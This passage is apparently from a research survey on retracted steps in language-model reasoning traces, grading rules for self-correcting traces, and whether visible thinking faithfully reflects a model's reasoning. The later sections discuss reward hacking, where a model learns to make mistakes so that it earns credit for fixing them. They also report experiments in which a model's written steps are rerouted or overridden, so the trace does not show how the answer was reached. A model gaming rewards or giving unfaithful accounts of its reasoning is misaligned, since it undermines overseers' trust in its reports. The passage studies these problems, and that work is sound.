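Other critics keep different parts of Boghossian's account. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the taking condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people gain by inference, though he doesn't object that it is incoherent. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential transitions*, treat inference as a move between thoughts that follows rules built into the mind's architecture. They hold that following such a rule is already an implicit kind of taking, and that explicit taking also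 requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the move.

On all of these accounts, a step that was an inference still counts as one after the thinker retracts it. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) draws a comparison with a maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's work and concludes that the student reasoned badly, not that the student made no inference. This supports the activity view, but it doesn't show that the answer is based on the bad inference.

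### Do language models infer anything?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They ask what can change a model's moves from one thought to another, rather than testing models directly against the taking condition. Someone who gets sick after eating a certain dish may feel nauseated by its smell long afterward, even after learning that the dish had been poisoned. Reasons don't break such an association. It fades if the person repeatedly encounters the smell without getting sick (extinction), or changes if the person comes to connect the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). If only these methods can directly change a move between thoughts, Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that the move is probably associative.

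They apply this test to four ways of changing what a model does:

- More pretraining works like extinction. A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia.
- Fine-tuning with human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages a response.
- Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, don't act on any particular move.
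- Chatting looks most like giving reasons. But it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model has beliefs, Gottlieb and colleagues say, they are stored in its weights, so nothing a user writes can become a belief or serve as the model's reason.

The point about chatting is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a reason must involve a lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, and Boghossian's account of inference is mainly about such judgments. Backtracking also happens without any change to the weights. If text in the context can express a passing judgment, step 3 of the product-84 trace at least looks like a response to a reason.

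Rothschild (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Language and Thought*, arguing that language models can make inferences about a wide range of subjects. One example is asking GPT-4o what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. By Rothschild's standard, a system reasons if it regularly draws fairly good conclusions in many areas and does more than repeat memorised text. This standard concerns performance, whereas Gottlieb and colleagues want to know what kind of process produces it. They warn that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making any inferences itself. For example, people can see because their visual systems solve inference problems for them, but nobody thinks that people themselves make inferences in order to see.

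The wording of a trace can't show whether retracted steps belong to the reasoning. Boghossian treats "so" and "therefore" as signs that a person takes the premises to support the conclusion, but a language model can learn these words from its training text, just as it can learn "wait". If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, neither the retracted steps nor the steps a model keeps are inferences, so their argument gives no reason to treat the two differently.

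### Five hard cases

| Case | Activity view | Support view | Use view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A, where no later step uses the illegal set | Belongs | Doesn't belong | Doesn't belong |
| Ending B, where the proof reuses the sum from step 2 | Belongs | The sum belongs, the claim about the set doesn't | Belongs, because of the sum |
| The model withdraws a step in words but goes on using it | Belongs | Depends on what counts as rejecting it | Belongs |
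| The model withdraws a step and later restores it | Belongs | Belongs once the answer rests on it again | Belongs once the answer uses it again |
| A wrong turn suggests the right method by luck | Belongs | Doesn't belong | Depends on what counts as a contribution |

The activity view gives the same result every time, so it can't help identify which parts of a trace matter to the answer.

Ending A shows that the use view should count an exclusion only if the answer needs it. In step 3, the model rules out the set {2, 2, 3, 7}. But ending A lists only sets of distinct integers, so this set would not have appeared in it anyway.

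Suppose the model retracts the illegal set in step 3 but later writes that 14 is possible "because 2, 2, 3 and 7 add up to it". The answer then rests partly on a bad reason, and leaving out the retracted step would make the reasoning look better than it was. Whether a step belongs to the reasoning should therefore depend more on whether the model later uses it than on whether the model retracted it.

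A model can reverse a retraction. Suppose that after step 4 it miscalculates 3 × 4 × 7 as 72 and withdraws {3, 4, 7}, then recalculates, gets 84 and restores the set. The set belongs to the reasoning on every view, but it is less clear whether the mistaken doubt does. Boghossian argues that a belief keeps its original basis unless the thinker explicitly reconsiders the matter. The model reconsidered here, so its acceptance of the set may now rest on the recalculation. The doubt led to the recalculation but is no reason to accept the set.

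One of Harman's principles, as Feldman reports it, is that people shouldn't give up a belief they can immediately and rationally get back. By that standard, the retraction may have been a mistake, but it was still a change of mind and so part of the activity of reasoning.

In the case of the lucky wrong turn, suppose the model writes that replacing two 2s with a 4 lowers the sum, then retracts this because 2 + 2 is already 4. That comparison leads it to work out how the sum and product of two numbers are related in general, which gives the inequality in ending B. The false claim led the model to the right method, but the proof of the inequality doesn't use that claim. If suggesting an idea counts as a contribution, the use view has to include every stray remark that happened to help. It is better to count only results and exclusions that the answer needs.

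With that restriction, the use view and the support view agree on all five cases and hardly differ, as long as we apply the support view to individual claims instead of whole steps and go by what the model relies on instead of what it retracts.

### Which disagreements are only about the word?

In his 2011 handout *Moral Reasoning*, Harman notes that "reasoning" can refer either to something people do or to an abstract structure. Boghossian suggests testing whether a dispute about such a word has any substance by asking what we need the concept for. Someone who studies how R1 searches for solutions needs the whole activity, including the dead ends, while someone who wants to know why 14 is correct needs only what supports it. Once both people say which sense they mean, they have nothing left to disagree about in ending A, because step 2 was part of the activity but the answer doesn't depend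 on it.

Philosophers still disagree about what it takes for an answer to rest on something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent of murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that shows the client is innocent. But the murder is so horrible, and the lawyer's wish to have caught the killer so strong, that the argument alone would not have convinced the lawyer. Only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees because the belief comes only from the cards.

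A trace could have the same structure. Suppose the illegal set in step 2 makes the model settle on 14, and it would answer 14 whatever it wrote afterwards. It then retracts the set and writes the valid argument in ending A. According to Lehrer, the answer can be based on that argument, but according to Goldman, it is based on the retracted attempt. Defining "reasoning" more carefully doesn't help, because they disagree about what supports the answer.

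Marshall Swain proposed a compromise in which, roughly, a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing. Researchers could test for this in a trace by removing step 2 and checking whether the argument in ending A is enough to lead the model to 14. Such an experiment could show what causes the answer and what would have caused it. But it wouldn't by itself settle the dispute between Lehrer and Goldman, who agree about the causes in the lawyer's case and still disagree about what the lawyer knows.

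The written argument is enough to check this answer, since it proves that 14 is right whatever led the model to write it. But the retracted attempt may matter more for predicting how the model will do on the next problem. A model that settles on 14 because of an illegal set could settle just as firmly on a wrong number.

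## How should a trace that corrects its own errors be graded?

How to grade a trace that corrects its own errors depends on what the grade is for. Grading only the final answer passes traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, while grading by the first wrong step fails sound arguments even when the model later corrects that step. Newer rules avoid both problems by giving credit for corrections. But they need a judge who can tell which steps the model has really abandoned, and some could reward a model for making mistakes that it can fix.

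### Grading by the first error

First-error grading judges a trace by its earliest wrong step and treats everything after it as spoiled. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made it standard with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label the steps of a model's maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and published 800,000 of these labels as the PRM800K dataset. The neutral label covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

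"Let's Verify Step by Step" used labels only up to the first wrong step, partly to limit labeling costs, since checking a solution only requires looking for its first mistake. This also simplified the comparison with training on final answers. Both methods show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one.

From these labels they trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities:

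score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.98 each gives a solution score of 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.05, the solution's score falls to about 0.04, even with the other nine unchanged. Using this score to pick one solution from many gave the correct answer on 78.2% of test problems.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the same idea into a test for graders. For each of 3,400 solutions, the grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or answer that there is none. They ignore later steps because it is unclear whether to call them correct. For example, if a solution calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the next steps may follow every rule of algebra and still use the wrong value. *ProcessBench* is still in use, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

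All of this suits a finished derivation, where an error, once made, stays in the solution. Many datasets go further and remove everything after the first error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes this as the usual practice. *AutoPRM* (2024) keeps the later steps but labels them all incorrect.

### What goes wrong when the model repairs a mistake

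Long traces almost always fail under this rule. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's traces had a median of 330 segments on one set of problems. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of containing an error, only about 4% of traces that long would be free of errors, and the grade would do little to separate traces that ended in a sound argument from those that didn't.

The theory behind the rule can also fail. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that a solution with any incorrect step has a wrong answer. It follows that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. By that criterion, the illegal set in step 2 of the product-84 trace counts as correct, because the trace later reaches 14.

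Early repaired mistakes can distort training too. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 for every right answer and, for a wrong answer, depends on the share of steps before the first error. If a model makes its only serious mistake at step 48 of a 50-step trace, that share is 47/50, or 94%. If the model had also made a slip at step 2 and fixed it at step 3, the share would be 1/50, or 2%.

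Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how existing graders handle repairs. They built two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer. In one set every step is right, and in the other the model makes mistakes and corrects them. The table shows how often three graders judged the solutions correct:

| Grader | No mistakes | Mistakes, then repairs |
|---|---|---|
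| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A grader that followed the first-error rule perfectly would fail every solution in the second set, so the drop reflects a difference in standards as well as a lack of skill.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out models that correct themselves. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of wrong steps in a model's internal computation. They studied an ordinary model because search and backtracking can obscure what happens in a single step.

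### Labels that recover after a repair

Yang and colleagues replace the first-error rule with two rules for steps that come after a mistake:

- **Error propagation.** A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
- **Error cessation.** A step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that has no errors.

They fine-tuned a model to write long reasoning in clearly separated steps, then gave its solutions and the two rules to OpenAI's o1, which labelled each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 1.7 million labelled examples. To compare whole solutions, they used the grader's score at the last step instead of multiplying all the step scores, so a repaired mistake doesn't permanently lower a solution's score.

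On a separate set of labelled steps, the new grader had an F1 score of 0.83 for identifying correct steps. The best existing grader scored 0.77, about what a grader would get by calling every step correct, because most steps were. When the new grader chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

It is less clear that the labels after the first error explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues trained another grader on the same solutions but cut each one at its first error. Its choices on the MATH problems were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a grader trained on the full labels. When they added more solutions to make up for the labels lost by cutting, the difference disappeared. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the grader trained on full labels still scored higher, 23.3% to 16.7%,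 but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

The Monte Carlo method is the usual way to label steps automatically. A model continues from a step several times, and the step counts as right if any continuation reaches the right answer. A model that repairs its mistakes will therefore make many wrong steps look right. When Yang and colleagues applied this method with two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

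*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses later corrections as evidence about earlier steps. A judge reads the rest of the trace and marks a step wrong if a later correction fixes a flaw that began in that step. Corrections of other flaws don't count against the step.

### Scoring what is left after each step

Jia and colleagues propose grading the active derivation instead of the text. After step t, a grader would turn the steps that still stand into a solution without backtracking. It would then estimate the probability f(Gₜ) that this solution contains an error. The grade for step t depends on how that probability changes:

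- If f(Gₜ) < f(Gₜ₋₁), the step improved the reasoning.
- If f(Gₜ) > f(Gₜ₋₁), the step introduced an error or made one worse.
- If the two are about equal, the step is neutral.

They propose this for traces with backtracking but have not tested it on them.

They did run the grader on the original product-84 solution, in which the model never notices the repeated 2. The estimated chance of an error was 0.18 after the first step and 0.03 after the second. It rose to 0.84 when the illegal set appeared and reached 0.94 at the answer.

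Suppose the probability estimates after the four steps of the trace with a repair were 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Step 2 raises the estimate by 0.7, step 3 lowers it by 0.7, and step 4 does not change it. The first two changes cancel because the active derivation is the same after step 3 as after step 1, so the grader reads the same text both times.

The grader still makes many mistakes. One version, trained only on final answers, found the first error in 33.4% of the faulty solutions to MATH problems in *ProcessBench* and passed 90.6% of those without errors.

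The rule also doesn't penalize a model for withdrawing correct work, and a better grader wouldn't fix this. Deleting steps can add an error only if it leaves another step without support, so a model that withdraws a correct solution, along with everything that depends on it, gets a neutral grade. If R1 had retracted its correct answer of 720 to the round-table problem, its grade would have stayed the same until it asserted 240 instead. A model could even keep a perfect score by withdrawing everything. Because the rule measures errors and not progress, it needs a second measure, such as the chance of reaching the right answer after the withdrawal.

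### Grading the repair itself

Another approach labels detection and repair separately. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides a trace into solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps, which replace the wrong ones. The final answer comes from the corrected version. The paper also reports error recall, the share of wrong steps that the model flags. A model could score 100% on this measure alone by flagging every step, including the correct ones.

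Its training method shows the model a correct beginning followed by a wrong step, and makes it more likely to flag and fix that step than to continue from it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 55.7% to 58.6%, or to 59.1% when the examples also explained the error. With only the first stage of training, which teaches the model to prefer right steps to wrong ones, it reached 57.1%.

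Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, reward the quality of reflection instead. A strong model such as GPT-4o gives each response a score from 0 to 10 based on five principles. The most important is truthfulness, which means neither inventing errors in correct steps nor approving wrong ones. The others ask whether the reflection:

- offers a correction or a next step
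- identifies exactly where the error is
- checks the work thoroughly
- adds something new

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.6% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning on its own critiques raised this to 60.2%, and reinforcement learning with the new reward to 63.1%. Wang and colleagues also report that reflection became more effective, measured as the share of reflection words that appear in correct responses. But this share automatically rises with accuracy, and would equal it if every response contained the same number of reflection words. It therefore can't show that any particular reflection helped.

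### Having a solver check each step

A formal solver can replace the model's opinion of its own steps with a logical test. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step while the model is writing. One model writes a step, and a second translates its premises, background assumptions and conclusion into formal logic. The solver then adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and assumptions. If the result is contradictory, the conclusion follows. The step's score is

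score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

A step's fidelity score is 1 if its premises come from the problem, its added assumptions are acceptable and all of them are consistent with each other, and 0 otherwise. Its verification score is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver can't decide, the step gets partial credit.

When a step's score, or the average score so far, falls below a threshold, the program removes the step. The model tries again from the last accepted point with a short account of what failed. So the program does the backtracking and keeps an active derivation.

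Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems, and results improved in 133 of 168 comparisons. On one set of logic problems, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed verification fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, while its accuracy dropped slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%. A grader who looked only at answers would have missed the improvement in the steps. However, the same solver chose the steps and did the final checking, so some drop in failed steps was to be expected.

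Solvers can also reject a sound step because of how it was translated. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into the proof-checking language Lean. In one example, the mathematics is sound, but the check fails because the translation cites a theorem in a form Lean doesn't accept.

Even with formal checking, what counts as an error depends on the convention used. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of cases where *LeanPRM*'s grader flagged a step before the one marked in *ProcessBench* rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the different conventions explain most of the gap in scores, but does not test this directly.

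### Contradictions and usefulness to a weaker reader

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues count backtracking, where the model notices an error, separately from unresolved contradictions, which the model never addresses. Within each set of problems, they compared how far into the trace each kind of step appeared in right and wrong traces from eight models.

Traces with wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps and more backtracking around the middle. Salimi and colleagues call unresolved contradiction the earliest sign of a wrong answer. But they attach the label to the earlier claim, and a judge can apply it only after reading the later claim that contradicts it, so someone watching the model write would not yet have that sign. Salimi and colleagues also checked only random samples of the judge's work and did not measure its overall reliability.

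Roytburg and colleagues grade a trace by whether a weaker model can use it. They took correct traces from 12 reasoning models, gave two small models increasingly long opening segments of each, and had them finish the problem. A trace scores well if the small models often reach the right answer, averaged over all the segments. A separate measure counts backtracking against a trace, because changes of direction can make it harder to follow.

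| Model | Accuracy | Rank for little backtracking | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 6 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

QwQ-32B backtracked the most of the 12 models and still ranked fourth for usefulness, so a trace with many retractions can still be useful. The length of such a trace may help, since longer traces tended to be more useful.

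On maths problems, when a weak model flagged a trace as wrong, it was also more often right if the trace came from a model with more useful traces (rank correlation about 0.9). For graduate-level science questions, this relation disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length. Three existing reward models gave scores that were almost unrelated to usefulness.

### One trace under nine rules

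The table applies these rules to the product-84 trace. It also shows the grade the trace would get if the model stopped after step 2 and answered 14. The grades are what each rule implies, not results from running the graders.

| Rule | Step 2, the illegal set | Step 3, the retraction | If the model stops after step 2 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No grade | No grade | Right | Right |
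| First error | Wrong | Wrong or ignored | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error propagation and cessation | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Change in the active derivation | Adds an error | Removes it | Contains an error | No error |
| Solution, detection and repair | Solution step, wrong | Detection | 0 of 1 errors flagged | 1 of 1 errors flagged |
| Quality of reflection | No reflection | True and specific | Nothing to reward | High score |
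| Solver during writing | Rejected | Never needed | Not allowed | Accepted, without steps 2 and 3 |
| Contradictions and backtracking | No mark | One backtrack | No contradiction | One backtrack, no unresolved contradiction |
| Usefulness to a weaker model | Useful, because it contains 14 | Adds little | High score | High score |

The first two rules disagree about the full trace, but neither distinguishes it from the version that stops after step 2. Grading by the final answer passes both versions, although one of them rests on an illegal set. Zheng and colleagues also found wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer, in 3.5% of those to school maths problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. First-error grading fails both versions because it cannot take account of step 3.

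Error propagation and cessation gives nearly the same result as scoring the active derivation. They differ on step 4, which is right under the first rule and neutral under the second, because the second records only changes in error. They may also differ on ending B, where the proof reuses the sum 2 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 14. A judge who treats step 2 as a single wrong step might mark ending B wrong for building on it, while one who separates the sum from the claim about the set would mark it right.

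The labels for detection and repair depend only on how the model handles its error, not on whether the proof is complete. A trace that fixed step 2 but never showed that 14 is the smallest sum would still have flagged every wrong step. Reflection quality doesn't measure completeness either, since an incomplete proof can contain a good correction.

Grading with a solver might give the two endings different scores. Ending A checks a finite list of sets, which a solver can easily do. Ending B relies on an argument about splitting any number into factors, and the solver might be unable to decide whether that argument is valid. Ending B would then get only partial credit for an equally good proof.

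If the model stops after step 2, counting contradictions misses the error, because no later step conflicts with the illegal set. The set conflicts only with the problem statement.

The usefulness score is misleadingly high because a weaker model that has seen only steps 1 and 2 can copy the 14. Because of this risk, Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without beginnings that already contained the right answer. The rankings mostly stayed the same, but for this trace only step 1 would remain.

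### Who decides what the model has retracted?

Every rule that forgives a corrected mistake needs someone to decide whether the correction is real. Yang and colleagues had people check the labels of three model judges. The checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The AIME solutions in the study averaged about 26 steps. If each judge's mistakes were independent, o1 would label every step correctly in about 38% of solutions that long, and GPT-4o would almost never do so.

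Mistakes about retractions matter most for the active derivation, because a wrongly deleted step is missing from every later state, while a wrong label affects only the step it is attached to. Fake corrections are especially harmful because the judge may delete an error that the argument still uses.

People find it hard to locate the first error too, even in solutions without retractions. For *ProcessBench*, experts with doctoral-level training looked for it in ordinary solutions, with a reference solution available. On the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on fewer than half of the solutions that turned out to contain an error. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts couldn't agree.

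### What deletion hides

Once a grader deletes retracted steps, a model that tried one illegal set looks the same as one that tried three hundred. This helps someone who only wants to know whether 14 is correct, but it hides most of the cost from someone who pays for the tokens.

Grading only the final derivation also hides the role of luck, because a careful search and a random one can end with the same proof. A model that searches at random will probably do worse on the next problem, but a grader can't see this from the final derivation. The grader can keep that information by reporting one result for the final derivation and another for the path, such as the number of errors and how long each went uncorrected.

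### Could a model learn to make mistakes in order to fix them?

Whether a model earns more reward by making a mistake and repairing it depends on how the developer turns grades into a reward. Under error propagation and cessation, the product-84 trace has three right steps and one wrong one, while a version that goes straight from step 1 to step 4 has two right steps.

| How the labels become a reward | Without the mistake | With the mistake and its repair |
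|---|---|---|
| Sum, with right = 1 and wrong = 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum, with right = 1 and wrong = −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, with right = 1 and wrong = 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Last step only | 1 | 1 |

Only the first method pays for the mistake. The average discourages it, which may also discourage a model from trying anything uncertain.

Jia and colleagues' rule is safe if the developer counts changes in both directions. The credit for each step is then f(Gₜ₋₁) − f(Gₜ), and over the whole trace everything cancels except the first and last terms:

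total credit = f(G₀) − f(G_T)

Making an error and removing it adds nothing to this total. But if the developer rewarded improvements without penalizing new errors, the model could repeatedly make and fix errors, gaining 0.7 each time with the numbers used earlier.

The evidence on whether models would do this is indirect. Wang and colleagues' truthfulness principle penalises invented errors, but a model could make a real error, correct it well and satisfy all five principles. Their accuracy gains don't rule this out, because a corrected mistake doesn't change the final answer.

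Training examples can also directly teach a model to write mistakes. Hu and colleagues turned about 6,000 of their solver-checked traces into fine-tuning data, each with a rejected step, a marker for backtracking and the corrected continuation. Because they also train the model on the rejected step, such steps become more likely. The method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* avoids this in its second stage by comparing only what comes after the mistake. The danger may be small in practice, since Ye and colleagues found that models trained on many mistakes from the start did not become error-prone. But those models learned from fixed examples and were not rewarded for repairs.

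Researchers could directly test the effect of a bonus for repairs by training two copies of a model, one with the bonus and one without, and comparing how often each gets a step wrong the first time. If the copy trained with the bonus made more of these errors but reached the same final accuracy, it would probably have learned to earn the bonus by making mistakes and then fixing them.

### Choosing a rule

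If only the answer matters and a program can check it, grading the final answer is enough. A reader who has to rely on the argument needs a grade for the steps that remain after retractions, because retracted mistakes don't weaken a proof that no longer uses them.

A grader that will read long traces should be trained on labels that can return to "correct" after a repair, since traces cut at the first error never contain a repair. For training the reasoning model, the safest reward never gives more for a mistake and its repair than for getting the step right the first time. Someone studying how a model searches, or monitoring it for problems, should keep the whole trace and count repaired errors, unrepaired errors and unresolved contradictions separately.

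First-error grading is still useful for these traces when applied to the steps that remain after the last retraction. Those steps form a finished derivation. If one of them is wrong, no later step retracts it, so finding the first wrong step is enough to show that the argument fails.

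## Can the visible thinking be read as the model's reasoning?

A reader can use the visible thinking as evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not as a reliable record. When a model writes "wait, that is wrong", the reader learns which step it has withdrawn, but not whether the model had relied on that step, whether it found the error the way it describes, or whether it then stopped using the step. Jiang and colleagues' fake corrections show that a model can go on using a step it has withdrawn. The other two questions are harder to test, because researchers have to alter the trace or look inside the model while it writes.

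### Planting errors in simple addition

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) chose adding two three-digit numbers as a task that a model might manage without writing anything down. They gave 256 traces in a fixed format to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400, then 30, then 5, and ends at 546. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first addition and at the start of the second, 511 + 30 = 541.

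In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the text and looked at the next result the model wrote. If they change the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on the text should write 641, and one that still writes 541 must have got that number from somewhere else. Averaged over five steps, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it followed the change only about half the time. They conclude that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the text.

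A test in the paper's appendix makes the text look more important. When only the second 511 was changed, the model followed the change 21.1% of the time, and when only the first was changed, 9.4%. When both were changed, it followed them every time. The trace also states the final sum twice before the model answers the user. Changing only the last statement never changed the answer, while changing both did so 99.2% of the time. So the model uses its written numbers when they agree, but when they disagree it usually relies on something else, such as the numbers in the question.

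In the second experiment, the model could continue freely after the planted error. Two people sorted 60 of the continuations into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 3,072.

| What the model does | Example | Hand labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error openly | After a planted 812, it writes "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follows the error through | It accepts 352 + 70 = 822 and gives the sum as 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
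| Reroutes the steps | It turns 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325 and gets 427 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Overrides the steps | Its written steps lead to 601, but it gives the sum as 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In 14 of the 60 hand-labelled cases (23.3%), shown in the last two rows, the model reaches the right answer, but the written steps don't explain how. For example, the rerouted equation is true, but the model could only have chosen 325 by working out that the planted 500 was 325 too many, and the trace doesn't include that calculation.

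The 60 continuations come from only five additions, each altered in 12 places, so the percentages are rough. Because the researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until it matched 57 of the 60 hand labels, this agreement isn't an independent check.

### Why an open correction is ambiguous

Rerouting and overriding are clear evidence that a trace is not a faithful account. An open correction is harder to interpret because two processes could produce it.

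In the first process, the model compares 112 + 100 with 812, detects the mismatch, and recalculates, so the correction does what it appears to do. In the second, the model has already worked out the final sum internally. It detects that the planted number would lead to a different sum, and writes a correction so that it can still give its original answer. "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" fits both processes equally well.

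The product-84 trace would be slightly better evidence of a real check. Its answer is 14 both before and after the retraction in step 3, so the model can't have withdrawn the illegal set merely to reach a different number. It could still have found the legal set {3, 4, 7} before it rejected the illegal one.

The word "wait" doesn't distinguish the cases either. In the overriding example, the model adds "Wait, let's recalc" immediately after writing 901. Someone counting "wait" would record a correction, even though the correct answer came first.

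This ambiguity also affects a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers plant an error and call the trace unfaithful if the final answer stays the same. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* that the answer also stays the same when a model finds the error and corrects it, so the test would treat a genuine correction as evidence of unfaithfulness.

### How the test changes the model's behaviour

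Another possible explanation for the low rates in the addition experiment is that the model normally uses its written numbers and stops only when they look wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this on the step that produces 541.

They first replaced the model's internal representation of the number at a single layer, leaving the text unchanged. At layers 5 to 19, the model mostly used the changed number. At earlier or later layers, it mostly produced the original result. They suggest that the earliest layers check the text for problems, so a change made after that check can go undetected. By the last layers, the output is already determined.

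They then recorded the model's attention patterns from 20 other additions and imposed them while it processed an altered one:

| Attention pattern | How often the model followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From other altered additions | 14.7% |
| From unaltered additions | 73.3% |

The 73.3% here is unrelated to the 73.3% of open corrections. The middle row is a control, and it shows that imposing a pattern does not by itself make the model follow the change. The model mostly relied on the written number with the attention it would use on normal text, but mostly avoided that number with its own attention.

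Subtracting a vector that promotes backtracking also raised the rate, from 21.1% to 56.6%. This suggests that an altered number triggers something like doubt in the model. However, the average difference between altered and unaltered activations didn't point along that vector, so it is unclear whether the model normally marks suspicious numbers this way.

If a model stops using a step because someone has altered it, the experiment makes the original trace look less faithful than it was. Other studies that plant errors have the same problem, because a model may detect planted errors more easily than its own mistakes. Tsui's finding is consistent with this, since ordinary models overlooked errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's text.

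This result may not generalise far. The effect was clearest at this one step. At the step where the model copies the final sum, imposing either kind of attention pattern made it follow the changed number less often, perhaps because the procedure itself does some damage. In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 relied on its written steps much more than GPT-OSS-20B did. Three-digit addition is also easy enough for a model to do internally, but it may need its written steps to solve a hard problem. However, Kang and colleagues expect some of the same behaviour on harder problems, because each step is still easy.

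### From the thinking to the final answer

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to backtracking than to other steps. They used six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from two collections, GPQA and the easier, more factual MMLU. They inserted a misleading restatement of the answer options into each trace. Some restatements shifted the labels by one, so that option A became option B. Others put a mistake in the option the model had chosen. They worded each restatement either as an ordinary step or as a backtrack.

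A model passed if it openly rejected the insertion and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the insertion and changed its conclusion to match. In 21 of 24 comparisons, models passed more often when the insertion was worded as a backtrack than as an ordinary step. For example, with moved labels on GPQA, QwQ-32B passed 69% of the time after a backtrack and 40% after an ordinary step. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes continues past an ordinary step without taking it into account, while a backtrack prompts it to re-evaluate.

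So text worded as a revision tends to affect what the model concludes. But researchers wrote these revisions, so the result doesn't show that a model's own revisions reflect errors it has found. The measure also counts a model as faithful if it openly rejects a revision and keeps its answer, the same pattern that *Schrödinger's CoT* shows to be ambiguous.

Xiong and colleagues then tested the link between the trace and the final answer. A reasoning model usually finishes its thinking and then writes an explanation for the user, which ends with the answer. The researchers changed the conclusion of the thinking, either by adding a bare statement that another option was correct or by adding a plausible argument for it, and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion.

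The models' final answers often didn't match the changed conclusion. The average match rate ranged across models from 20% to 46% on GPQA and from 13% to 82% on MMLU. Reinforcement learning seems to have weakened the link between the conclusion and the answer. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 matched the changed conclusion 82% of the time on MMLU. Skywork-OR1, which its developers made by training that model further with reinforcement learning, matched it 50% of the time.

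The explanation a model writes after its thinking can also change the answer. For four of the six models, about 30% of GPQA answers differed when the model had to answer immediately after thinking instead of explaining first. In one case, QwQ's thinking about a survey question on Tunisia ends by choosing B, 39%. The model gives B when it has to answer at once, but when it can explain first, it writes that 39% is inconsistent with the data and answers A, 24%.

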